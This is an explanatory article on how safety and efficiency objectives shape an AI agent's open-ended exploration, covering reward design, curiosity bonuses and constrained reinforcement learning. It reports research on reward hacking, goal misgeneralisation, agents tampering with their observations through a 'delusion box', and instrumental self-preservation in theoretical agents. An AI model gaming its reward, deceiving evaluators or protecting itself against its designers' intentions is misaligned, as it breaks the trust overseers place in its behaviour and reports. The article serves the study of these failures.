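# How an AI system's other objectives shape the way it pursues an open-ended goal

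## What an open-ended goal leaves undecided

An open-ended goal, such as exploring, learning or discovering, has no final state and no fixed standard for how much is enough. Someone who tells an AI system to explore a building has not told it which parts of the building matter, how thorough to be, or what risks it may take and resources it may use. The system still decides these points through its actions, and it often has other objectives that can guide these choices. A security objective is a goal of avoiding harm, loss or intrusion (to the system itself, its users, or a computer network it looks after). An efficiency objective is a goal of using less time, energy, computation or money. The question of how an open-ended goal's gaps get filled arises in robotics when researchers decide when a mapping robot should stop, and in AI safety when a trained system pursues something its designers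 never intended.

### Reward, policy and learned goal

Much of the relevant research uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns from a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, describes the parts of this setup. The learning system, called the agent, receives observations from an environment, such as a maze or a building, and responds with actions. Its policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on what it has observed. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total of these numbers.

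Designers write the reward, but the agent may end up pursuing something else. A trained policy is usually a large neural network with no line that states its goal, so "learned goal" here means the goal that an agent's choices show it to be pursuing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar notion. It counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if the behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, even if the agent does not represent the goal internally or desire it.

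Several goals can fit the same behaviour. Suppose an agent always goes to the kitchen, and the kitchen is always the only room with a light on. Its goal may be to reach the kitchen or to reach the light, and nobody can tell which until a different room is lit. A situation unlike those met in training is called out of distribution, and a change from training situations to such unfamiliar ones is called a distribution shift.

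### Closed goals and open ones

"Reach the exit" is a closed goal because it specifies when the agent is done, and anyone can check whether the agent has reached the exit. Closed goals still leave some things undecided, such as whether the agent may break down a door on the way.

The goal "explore the building" doesn't specify when to stop. Researchers define open-endedness in several ways, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) compares three of them. The simplest comes from *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, by Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023): an observer considers a process open-ended if, at any point in time, it will later produce something new to that observer. The number of distinct new things therefore grows without bound. Exploring a building doesn't strictly meet this definition, because a building has only so many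 rooms. But agents have finite lifespans too, and what matters here is that the goal has no stated stopping point.

Novelty in this definition depends on the observer. As Sigaud and colleagues note, a naive observer could accept counting upwards from one as open-ended, while a demanding one would require something substantially new. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) adds a second requirement, that the observer can learn from what it sees. By that paper's definition, a television showing random noise is not open-ended, because an observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then sees nothing new. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise stays novel, but it is not open-ended either, because nothing learned from earlier channels helps to predict the next one.

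On this account, what is interesting depends on the observer's loss function, the formula that scores its prediction errors. The choice of loss function is one way another objective can influence what the observer finds interesting. If the function counted only mistakes about hazards, the observer would find a room very different after a gas leak but unchanged after redecoration.

**How much is enough.** In *Estimating Map Completeness in Robot Exploration*, Luperto, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) describe deciding when a mapping robot should stop as an open challenge. In one run, the robot had mapped 98% of the area after 90 minutes, then spent another hour going back and forth to finish corners. They cite earlier work in which up to 71% of the exploration time went on the last 10% of the area. They use a neural network to estimate whether a partial map is complete enough, and stopping based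 on its output saved 40% of the time on average, compared with covering everything.

But that verdict depends on a rule the researchers chose. They labelled a training map unfinished if it covered less than 70% of the area or if its largest unexplored patch exceeded one square metre. A fixed time limit is simpler, but *Biasing Frontier-Based Exploration with Saliency Areas* (2025) points out that it does not guarantee a complete map.

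**How much time and energy to use.** *Information Gain Is Not All You Need* (Ericson, Pedro and Jensfelt, 2025) separates two tasks that are both called exploration. In one, the robot lacks the battery or time to cover the whole environment, so it should collect the most informative views it can within that limit. In the other, it must map everything to some standard, and because the total information is essentially the same whatever it does, it should take the shortest route. In simulations where robots had to map everything, those with a stronger preference for informative views travelled further, because they skipped small leftover areas and had to come back for them.

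An instruction to explore does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so that has to be decided some other way. An agent may learn the most in completely unknown regions, but it also knows the least about the dangers there. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) deals with this by giving each robot in a team its own numerical tolerance for unknown risk.

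### A survey robot

An imaginary robot makes the differences easier to see. Its designers train it to survey buildings, and they give it one point for each room it enters that it has not seen before. Nothing else earns or costs anything. In the training buildings, the unseen rooms are also where the unfamiliar sights are, and the undiscovered hazards, and the unmapped floor. A robot could therefore score well with any of several learned goals. Take three copies that all scored well:

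- The novelty robot explores for the sake of novelty. It heads for whatever is least like what it has met already.
- The hazard robot explores to find whatever could harm it. (The thing it protects is itself, not the people in the building.)
- The coverage robot explores to cover the most floor per unit of battery.

Suppose the robots enter a building unlike the training ones, where a long corridor leads to a small closet. The novelty robot goes to the closet if it looks unusual, and the hazard robot goes if the closet could hide something dangerous. The coverage robot skips it, because the trip would use a lot of battery to cover two square metres. It goes first to a large empty hall instead and sweeps it from end to end, while the other two only look in from the doorway.

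The three robots also respond differently to smoke coming from under a door. The novelty robot may go straight in. The hazard robot comes close enough to find out what is burning and then keeps its distance. The coverage robot treats the room like any other, unless getting in takes extra energy. If somebody moves a leaking gas cylinder into a room that all three have already visited, only the hazard robot has a continuing reason to go back, even though the designers' reward doesn't count second visits.

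The robots would also finish at different times. The novelty robot finishes when it stops finding anything new, and the coverage robot when the next stretch of floor would take more battery than it has left or than the floor is worth. The hazard robot has to rule out every place where a danger could be, which might take far longer. An engineer who had seen only the training scores could not predict any of this.

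### Competing, limiting and replacing

Another objective can compete with exploration, limit how the agent explores, or replace the purpose of its exploration.

An objective competes when the agent trades it off against exploring. Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*, study robots that map hazards which may destroy them. They hold the robot's beliefs, sensors and planner fixed and vary only the formula that ranks the possible paths. One of the formulas is a plain trade-off:

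score = information gained − weight × probability of losing the robot

Another formula handles the same concern with a limit. The system chooses the path with the most information among those whose probability of loss stays below that limit.

A trade-off between information and risk can lead to a different choice from a ceiling on risk, as some invented figures show. Suppose a path through the boiler room yields 5 units of information with a 30% chance of losing the robot, and a path along the corridor yields 3 units with a 10% chance. The boiler room offers 2 more units of information but adds 0.2 to the risk, so a robot using the trade-off prefers it only if the weight on risk is below 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10. With a weight of 5 the robot takes the boiler room. With a weight of 20 it takes the corridor, and so does a robot with a 20% ceiling on risk. If the boiler room instead yields 50 units, the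 robot with the weight of 20 goes in (50 − 6 = 44, against 3 − 2 = 1 for the corridor). The robot with the ceiling still takes the corridor, because the boiler room's risk is above 20% however much information it yields.

Efficiency can act as a limit in the same way. In *Autonomous Exploration with Terrestrial-Aerial Bimodal Vehicles* (2025), a robot that can both drive and fly stops exploring when its remaining energy or time falls to a cautious estimate of what it needs to return home. This rule restricts where the robot can go and for how long, but doesn't affect what it looks for.

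In replacement, the agent still goes into unknown places, but the other objective determines what counts as new, where to look and when to stop. The closest real case comes from ETH Zürich. *SAFARI* (Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues, 2026) presents detection, mapping and path-planning software for a four-legged robot that surveys outdoor areas for possibly hazardous objects before people go in. The robot's map marks each place as showing evidence of a hazard, sufficiently inspected, or inconclusive. Whether an inspection is sufficient depends on the size of the object, since the camera detects small objects only from nearby. A patch of ground seen from a distance can therefore be sufficiently inspected for objects the size of a trash can but still unexplored for objects the size of a bottle. Here a security objective, which covers the people as well as the robot, defines what "unexplored"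 means.

The hazards also hold the SAFARI robot back, because its planner accounts for how close they are. The researchers write that such an object "must attract and repel at once". They contrast this with earlier robots for radiation surveys, which used their readings to avoid dangerous areas but not to decide where to look next. A single objective can therefore encourage exploration and limit it at the same time.

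Replacement differs from competition, even competition with a very large weight on risk. If that weight grows large enough, the robot stays by the entrance, whereas a robot that now explores in order to find hazards may explore harder than it did before, and in more dangerous places. One way to tell them apart would be to offer the robot an unfamiliar, plainly harmless room next door, such as a store of theatre costumes. A novelty-seeking robot that merely weighs risk, or has a ceiling on it, will go in because there is almost no risk, but the hazard-seeking robot has no reason to.

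In SAFARI, the engineers chose the replacement. If a replacement arose in training instead, nobody would have chosen it, and it could be hard to notice as long as the robot kept entering new rooms.

### How a goal carries over

Goal generalisation is how a learned goal carries over to situations outside training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) treats it as the problem of predicting what an agent will pursue in a new situation, given how it was trained. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

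An AI system can fail in a new situation because it loses competence or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did both. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it still navigated skilfully past every obstacle, but it followed the partner and accumulated penalties. The distinction matters because a remedy for incompetence can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with an internal model of the world and an internal estimate of reward. If the estimate is biased, improving the model of the world only helps the agent plan more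 competently towards the wrong outcome.

The other failure is a badly written reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. The feedback itself rewarded the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward can be correct throughout training. It was correct in the report's other example, in which an agent ignored a coin that researchers had moved and went to where the coin used to be.

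The survey robot could fail in any of these three ways. If it drives into glass doors because it never encountered glass in training, its skills have failed to generalise. If its designers rewarded it for opening doors and it opens and shuts the same door all day, the reward was badly specified. If it was trained with the right reward and has the right skills but still leaves closets out of the survey, its goal has misgeneralised.

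The last verdict assumes that the designers wanted the closets explored, as the reward of one point per room suggests. With an open-ended goal, that kind of assumption is often doubtful. People who asked for exploration may have had no view on whether the robot should revisit a finished room, in which case it did not miss any intended goal. "Goal generalisation" is the safer term in such cases.

Another objective can come to shape exploration in several ways. Designers may write it into the reward. Training may fail to distinguish it from the intended goal because both earn the same reward. It may be left over from an earlier stage of training. An agent may come to treat exploring as one instance of some broader value, a process Richard Ngo calls value systematization. Or the conflict may appear only in deployment, when an instruction to explore conflicts with values the system already has.

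## Turning an instruction to explore into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, so a designer who wants a robot to explore has to decide what to measure. The obvious measures can fail quickly. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau describe a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, which soon learns to do both forever by turning in circles.

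Researchers usually try to reward something closer to discovery. An exploration bonus, also called intrinsic reward, is reward for novelty, surprise or information. A task reward, also called extrinsic reward, comes from the environment for an outcome the designer chose. Designers often add the two together:

total reward = task reward + weight × exploration bonus

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried this on five Atari games in which points are rare. With an untuned bonus weight of 0.01, the agents scored higher in four of them. In most of their experiments, though, they left out the task reward. The agent then learns to seek whatever the bonus measures, so the choice of bonus matters a great deal.

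### Counting visits

The simplest bonus rewards the agent for being where it has seldom been:

bonus = β / √N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, and β is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit to a room earns 1 point, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. A survey robot that followed this formula exactly would never finish, because the bonus shrinks without reaching zero. It would keep heading for the rooms it had visited least, and a closet would earn it the same bonus as a hall visited equally often.

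The formula also doesn't define a state. If each room is one state, a room that changes after the robot's visit doesn't count as new. But if each camera image is a state, a passing shadow creates a new one, and almost everything the robot sees counts as new. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that plain counting isn't feasible in environments with very many unique states. "Pseudo-count" methods replace the table of visits with a model of how likely each observation is, and derive an approximate count from that likelihood. Whether two views of a room count as the same place then depends on the model.

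### Prediction error

A second family of bonuses rewards surprise. The agent learns a model that predicts what it will observe after each action, and it earns more when the prediction is worse. Burda and colleagues used this version:

bonus = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

The agent sees an image x, takes action a and then sees a new image x′. The function φ turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and f is the model's prediction of the features of x′. The bonus is the squared distance between f and the actual features, φ(x′). An agent that maximizes only this bonus goes wherever its predictions fail and stops exploring anything it can predict, however useful.

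The choice of features affects which surprises are rewarded. Burda and colleagues compared four options. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the errors. A network with fixed random weights worked surprisingly well. So did "inverse dynamics" features, which a network learns by guessing which action the agent took from the images before and after a step. These features tend to capture what the agent can immediately affect and may leave out what it can't. A survey robot using them might not register smoke drifting under a door, because none of its actions changes the smoke, even though nobody told it to ignore fires.

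The study is old, but it clearly shows how an agent behaves when a bonus is its only objective. It covered 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. Agents with inverse dynamics features scored more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, even though their training didn't use the points. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

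The researchers suggest that curiosity helps an agent win because game designers lay out their games so that new sights lie on the way to winning, not because curiosity is a general drive to play well. In a few games, seeking new sights didn't lead to winning, and the curious agent did worse than the random one.

Pong shows the difference more clearly. When curious agents controlled both paddles, their rallies grew longer, but they didn't learn to beat each other. The rallies kept lengthening until the game emulator broke down, cycled randomly through background colours and stopped responding. Someone who watched only the early rallies might have thought the agents were learning to win.

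### The noisy television

If surprise earns reward, an agent can collect a lot of it by finding something that nobody can predict. The standard example is a television that shows random channels. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs*, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, and the problem with random environments emerged almost at once. The first remedy, from the same year, was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction errors over time. Static on a screen earns nothing under that rule, because practice doesn't make it more predictable.

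Burda and colleagues did not see the problem in their games, so they built an environment to test it, a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees either way or stand still. The task's only reward was 1 point for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, whereas agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

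The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though with enough training some agents still came to reach the goal consistently. These agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, which an agent told only to explore would not be.

This happens because the formula rewards prediction error, and even a perfect model of a random event makes errors. The expected bonus for a perfect model equals the event's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The designer meant a large error to indicate something the agent hasn't learned yet, but it can also indicate something no one could learn. Errors can also stay large because the model is weak or the agent sees only part of its environment. For example, a survey robot that never learned how mirrors work might spend its whole battery in front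 of one.

Exploration bonuses differ in how they handle a noisy television. Inverse dynamics features filter out some noise that the agent doesn't control, but they are vulnerable when the agent holds the remote, because its own action sets off the noise. Agents with bonuses based on visit counts have avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds. That makes sense when the television has a limited number of screens, since the bonus for each screen shrinks as its count rises. Visit counts should help much less when every burst of static is a new state.

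Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires that an observer can learn from what it sees. A prediction-error bonus doesn't include this requirement, so a designer who has the definition in mind can still train an agent to watch static.

### Novelty and information

Random network distillation changes what the agent has to predict. The designer sets up a network h with random weights and never changes it. A second network, g, learns to copy h's outputs on the observations that the agent has met:

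bonus = ‖g(x) − h(x)‖²

The copy is accurate on familiar views and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. Because h always gives the same output for the same image, uncertainty about which image comes next doesn't by itself keep the error high. A survey robot that pursued only this bonus would head towards views unlike those it has seen. A repainted office might bring as large a bonus as an undiscovered one, and a television that kept showing different pictures could still keep the robot watching.

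Information gain comes closer to the ordinary meaning of learning. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment, with a probability for each, and earns reward when its uncertainty falls:

bonus = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

H is again entropy, but of the agent's beliefs. Suppose the survey robot knows that one of four rooms has a gas leak and considers them equally likely, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. A meter reading that narrows the leak to two rooms leaves 1 bit, and the robot receives a bonus of 1. If it tosses a coin that it knows to be fair, each result carries 1 bit of surprise but doesn't change its beliefs about the world, so it receives no bonus. An agent that maximizes only this bonus runs whichever test best separates its hypotheses, and has no reason to act once it has settled them.

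### Control and interest

Two other translations drop surprise as the main idea. Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can affect what happens next:

empowerment(s) = the maximum, over ways of choosing the action A, of I(A; S′)

S′ is the state that follows, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A junction from which the robot can reach eight rooms has an empowerment of 3 bits, while a closet with one exit, where the robot can only leave or stay, has an empowerment of 1 bit.

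A robot that strictly maximized this bonus would park at the junction with a full battery, where it could enter any room but would have no need to. It would ignore a television that it couldn't influence. It would also protect itself, because a wrecked robot has only one possible future, and the logarithm of one is zero, so it would earn no bonus. The formula rewards keeping options open, which few people mean by "explore".

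Designers can also leave the judgement to a language model, as in Motif, which draws its exploration reward from a model's preferences between descriptions of events in a game. In the simplest form of the idea:

bonus = the language model's interest score for a description of what the agent saw

This avoids the static, because the judge will rate a description such as "a screen showing noise" as dull the second time, provided it has a record of the first. But the agent now seeks whatever sounds interesting in a description. A survey robot would earn more reward for finding a grand piano in a boiler room than for finding a hairline crack that its captions never mention. The judge's training and prompt also influence which discoveries it rates highly.

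Exploration bonuses are now also used to train language models. In 2025 and 2026, developers commonly trained these models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, rewarding answers that passed an automatic check. A model trained this way can settle on a few ways of answering and stop trying others. One countermeasure, an entropy bonus, rewards the model for spreading its probability over several possible next words. Another counts how often the model has produced each final answer and gives a larger reward for rare ones. A third rewards a response as novel if the model gave it a low probability.

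These bonuses treat different things as exploration. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and the model can reach it by algebra or by geometry. A bonus that counts final answers treats the two solutions as the same and gives extra credit for a wrong answer of 13. An entropy bonus may lead the model to write the algebraic solution in varied wording. A bonus for improbable text can favour a new method or gibberish. The reward for correctness limits these effects, so exploration here is mostly a means to right answers.

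### Agents whose only goal is knowledge

Some theoretical work drops the task reward entirely and studies how an ideal explorer would behave. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reward-seeker that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as evidence arrives and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

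*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces AIXI's reward with knowledge. The resulting agent needs no teacher and aims to explore its whole world optimally. Orseau proved that the agent's behaviour converges to the best possible for this goal under a certain class of horizon functions, which set how much the agent weighs different future times. AIXI has no such guarantee for its goal of maximising reward.

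Even here "knowledge" needs a formula. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out three. Let ξ be the probability that the agent's weighted mixture of hypotheses gave to everything it has observed so far:

- The Square agent's utility is −ξ.
- The Shannon agent's utility is −log ξ.
- The KL agent's utility is information gain, as defined above.

The Square and Shannon agents look for observations they consider improbable. In a world without randomness, an improbable observation always rules out some possibility, so they behave as knowledge-seekers. In a random world, they can keep seeking out noise.

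Aslanides and colleagues tested simplified versions in a small grid world where one tile gave rewards at random. In one setup, the agents knew everything except where this tile was. The Square and Shannon agents stayed at the tile after finding it, because its rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. The KL agent had nothing more to learn and wandered at random. In a second setup, the agents also had to learn the layout of the maze, and the KL agent explored far more than the others. In one illustrated run, it found the reward tile early, ignored it and had discovered over 90% of the maze by step 440.

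The same formula therefore produced aimless wandering in one setup and a thorough search in the other, depending on what the agent could be uncertain about. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes knowledge as an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior", meaning the hypotheses the agent considers and the probabilities it starts with. That qualification matters a lot for an open-ended goal, because a survey robot whose hypotheses concern only the positions of walls will learn nothing from a gas leak, however perfectly it maximises information.

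Ring and Orseau tested the knowledge-seeker in a thought experiment about cheating. They give an agent a "delusion box", a device that can change what it observes before the observation reaches it. Their setting assumes computable worlds without randomness, and they offer arguments for most of their statements and not full proofs. They compare four agents:

- The reward-seeker sets the box to show maximum reward. It does so at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds 1 / (2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. With r = 0.5, that is two thirds.
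- The goal-seeker sets the box to show that it has achieved its goal.
- The prediction-seeker, which earns utility for correct predictions, has the box show it something predictable and so blinds itself.
- The knowledge-seeker has little use for the box. It already knows what it told the box to show, so the display can't rule out any further hypotheses about the world outside.

The argument for the knowledge-seeker applies only to an ideal version that already knows how its environment responds, though Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. That seems to go further than the argument supports, because the argument gives reason to think such an agent would stay interested in the real world but doesn't cover how it would treat the people in it.

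### Survival as a means

Whether a pure explorer protects itself depends on how being destroyed affects its bonus. Burda and colleagues faced a practical version of this question in games, which usually send a signal when the player dies. A training system can use that signal to stop counting future reward. An agent that earns a positive bonus at every step would then have a reason to stay alive, whatever it was curious about, and one with negative rewards would have a reason to die quickly. The researchers removed the signal, so death became another event that moves the player somewhere in the game.

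Their agents still avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. By the same reasoning, the agents would have sought death if it had led somewhere new.

Ring and Orseau also consider a harsher kind of death, in which the environment can overwrite the agent's program. A knowledge-seeker has to prevent this to keep choosing its actions intelligently, and they describe it as somewhat more timorous than before. But it doesn't become a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original program intact, because staying intact isn't enough to keep learning. A survival agent will stop exploring in some environments, for example after one of its actions has caused the environment to delete its program for a step.

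In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) extend the theory to random environments. They assume a countable set of hypotheses, and their main case includes every computable random environment. They show that the KL agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. The agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, so it doesn't have to jump off a roof to learn what would happen.

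This apparent caution comes from the information the agent would lose, and it gives little protection. Suppose the safe rooms in a building hold 20 bits of information for the survey robot, and the boiler room holds 5. Entering the boiler room carries a 30% chance of destroying the robot, just after it has learned what is there. If the robot goes there first, its expected total is 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 19 bits. If it goes there last, it gets 20 + 5 = 25, and if it never goes, it gets 20. A robot that maximizes only total information, regardless of how long it takes, will therefore explore the safe rooms first and then enter the boiler room, even if doing so is certain to destroy it.

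### When an agent has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a bleaker result. It concerns reward-seekers that explore in order to find more reward, and not agents whose only goal is knowledge. The agents in question meet a standard called strong asymptotic optimality:

V\*(history) − V(history) → 0, with probability 1, in every computable environment

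V is the expected future reward of the agent's policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and V\* is the same quantity for the best policy available from the same point. An agent that has fallen into a trap still meets the standard if it does as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

The theorem needs one further assumption, called No Heaven, which is that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximum reward forever. Given that, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", which means that it reaches a point after which it never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring its destruction about. The authors count incapacitation as a serious loss because a person or an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself would have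 lost much of its ordinary capacity to act.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent has opened a certain valve ten times, with poor results, and never opens it again. There is a computable world that matches the true one so far, but where an eleventh attempt would bring maximum reward forever. If the agent never makes that attempt, it can't tell the two worlds apart, and in the second one it falls permanently short of the best policy. Since the guarantee covers every computable world, the agent has to keep trying the valve. The same applies to every other computable course of action, in any recognisable situation that keeps coming up.

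Some of those courses of action are dangerous. If one of them has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, this upper limit is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker conclusion for agents that meet only a weaker, averaged version of the standard.

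The main question is whether anyone should want such a guarantee. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, which meant giving up on asymptotic optimality. AIXI can give up on it too. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or test an action that may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time, or never. Testing once at the start is worthwhile because its expected value is 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe reward. But if a test at step 100 fails, the chance of success is so small that the agent does better never to test again.

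The theorem doesn't transfer directly to a pure knowledge-seeker, because its proof relies on an imagined world that gives the maximum reward forever, and an agent whose starting beliefs have finite entropy can gain only a finite amount of information. But a knowledge-seeker may still be at risk. Two of the reward-seekers that the paper discusses, BayesExp and Inq, choose their exploratory actions by expected information gain, as the KL agent does, and both end up destroyed or incapacitated.

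Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can reach any state from any other, so every mistake is recoverable. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands its exploration to a mentor. Mentee decides when to explore based only on how much information it expects to gain, and the more it expects, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. But this guarantee covers only reward, and safety depends on a mentor who can be trusted not to explore recklessly.

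## Adding a reward for safety or speed to a reward for exploring

An exploration bonus alone does not reward the survey robot for coming back undamaged or for finishing before its battery dies. Designers who want either have to build it into training. They usually subtract a penalty from the reward, set a limit the robot may not exceed, or penalize the robot for the time it takes. Any of these can keep the robot out of the same room, but their effects differ when something else changes.

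Suppose the robot has one trip left and three options:

| Plan | Steps | Novelty | Chance of breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Go to room A | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Go to room B | 8 | 3 | 20% |

Any breakdown in room B happens after the robot has looked around, so the trip earns 3 points of novelty whether or not the robot breaks down. A robot rewarded only for novelty therefore goes to room B.

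### Putting a price on breakdowns

The simplest method is a weighted sum, like the trade-off in the boiler-room example:

score = novelty − breakdown cost × chance of breakdown

Room A scores 1 and room B scores 3 − 0.2 × penalty, so they tie when the penalty for a breakdown is 10 points. If the penalty is larger, the robot prefers room A. This security objective protects only the robot. If the robot could also injure someone, the designers would need another term for injuries.

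The threshold of 10 depends on the scale of the novelty points. Suppose the designers set the cost at 8, which lets the robot into room B. Exploration bonuses usually shrink as an agent learns. Once both rooms are worth half as many points, the threshold falls to 5, and the robot avoids room B even though the cost is still 8. If a new bonus formula doubled the original points instead, the threshold would rise to 20, and a cost of 15 would no longer keep the robot out.

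Some researchers keep the objectives separate. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, describes a reward with a separate number for each objective. Room B offers more novelty than room A but takes more steps and carries more risk, so neither room is better on every objective. Someone still has to decide how much novelty would justify a breakdown. A weighted sum also includes that decision, but as a single number that is easy to overlook.

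### Setting a limit

A ceiling on risk, like the one in the boiler-room example, makes the task a constrained decision process:

maximise novelty, subject to chance of breakdown ≤ 10%

Room B has a 20% chance of breakdown, so the limit rules it out whatever its novelty.

A training algorithm can't simply delete the forbidden plans, because it doesn't know the risks in advance. A common solution is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable price:

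training score = novelty − λ × (chance of breakdown − 10%)

The designers choose the limit, and the algorithm adjusts λ. It raises λ while the robot exceeds the limit and lowers λ, but never below zero, while the robot stays under the limit. If λ starts at zero, the robot goes to room B, which puts it over the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 10, room A scores higher and the robot switches. If room B offered 300 points, λ would keep rising until it passed (300 − 1) ÷ 0.2 = 1,495.

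This method has two drawbacks. While λ is still rising, the robot keeps visiting room B and breaks down on one in five of those trips, which is harmless in a simulation but expensive in a real building. The second drawback is that a constrained decision process normally limits the average risk across trips. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two rooms has an average risk of 10% and an average novelty of 2, so it meets the limit and finds more novelty than a robot that always picks room A. Designers who want to rule out room B have to apply the limit to every trip.

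Limits and penalties can also be combined. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour, retells the case of simulated agents that learned to play hide-and-seek. In an early version the playground had no edges, and the hiders learned to grab a piece of wall and run away with it forever. The researchers built walls around the playground and added a penalty for how far agents got outside it.

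### Charging for time

A step penalty subtracts a fixed amount p for every step the robot travels:

- Room A scores 1 − 2p.
- Room B scores 3 − 8p.
- Staying put scores 0.

The two rooms score the same at p = 1/3, and above that the robot chooses room A. Above p = 1/2, room A's score is negative too, so the robot does best by staying where it is. An efficiency objective that is slightly too strong therefore stops the robot from exploring at all.

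Penalties that don't change a robot's choice separately can change it when designers combine them. The robot still chooses room B with only a step penalty of 0.2 or only a breakdown penalty of 5. With both, room B scores 3 − 1.6 − 1 = 0.4 and room A scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the robot chooses room A.

Step penalties are so common that designers may not think of them as an objective. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a theorem about added rewards, Klassen (2016) uses a grid world in which an agent has to reach the opposite corner and the only reward is −1 per step. The agent goes to the corner because the penalties stop when it arrives. A step penalty works only if some plans end sooner than others. If the survey robot were penalized for every minute of a survey with a fixed length, all its plans would lose the same amount and its choice wouldn't change.

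The discount factor, γ, is even easier to overlook. It is a number between 0 and 1, and the algorithm multiplies a reward by it once for every step the agent has to wait. Room A is then worth γ² and room B is worth 3γ⁸. These values are equal when γ is about 0.83, and the robot prefers room A when γ is lower. Unlike a step penalty, discounting never makes staying put the best plan here, because the discounted novelty stays above zero.

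Researchers often use a discount factor of 0.99 by default. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), which compares agents that keep learning as their environment changes, lists it among the standard settings for one of those agents. At 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts less than 1% as much. A robot with this setting would choose room A over a room with a novelty of 100 that is 500 steps away.

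Discounting also weakens safety penalties. If a risky shortcut wears out the robot's motor and the breakdown comes 500 steps later, a penalty of 1,000 points counts for less than 7 when the robot decides whether to take the shortcut. Designers may have chosen the discount factor to make training stable, without considering how much future damage matters.

Rules meant to save training time can also restrict exploration. Dharna and colleagues describe a standard task in which a simulated humanoid learns to walk. The simulation normally restarts as soon as the torso drops below a certain height, because simulating a fallen robot wastes computation. This rule also keeps the robot from discovering ways of moving that take its torso below that height. In one project, researchers removed the rule and rewarded new ways of moving, and a robot learned to walk without using its feet.

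### When the added reward takes over

A second reward can also displace the goal it was meant to support. *Goal Hijacking*, an undated blog post, describes an agent that gets a large reward for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and a small bonus for novelty on the way. The bonus works as intended, but the world is so big that there is always something new to see, so the agent has a reason never to finish.

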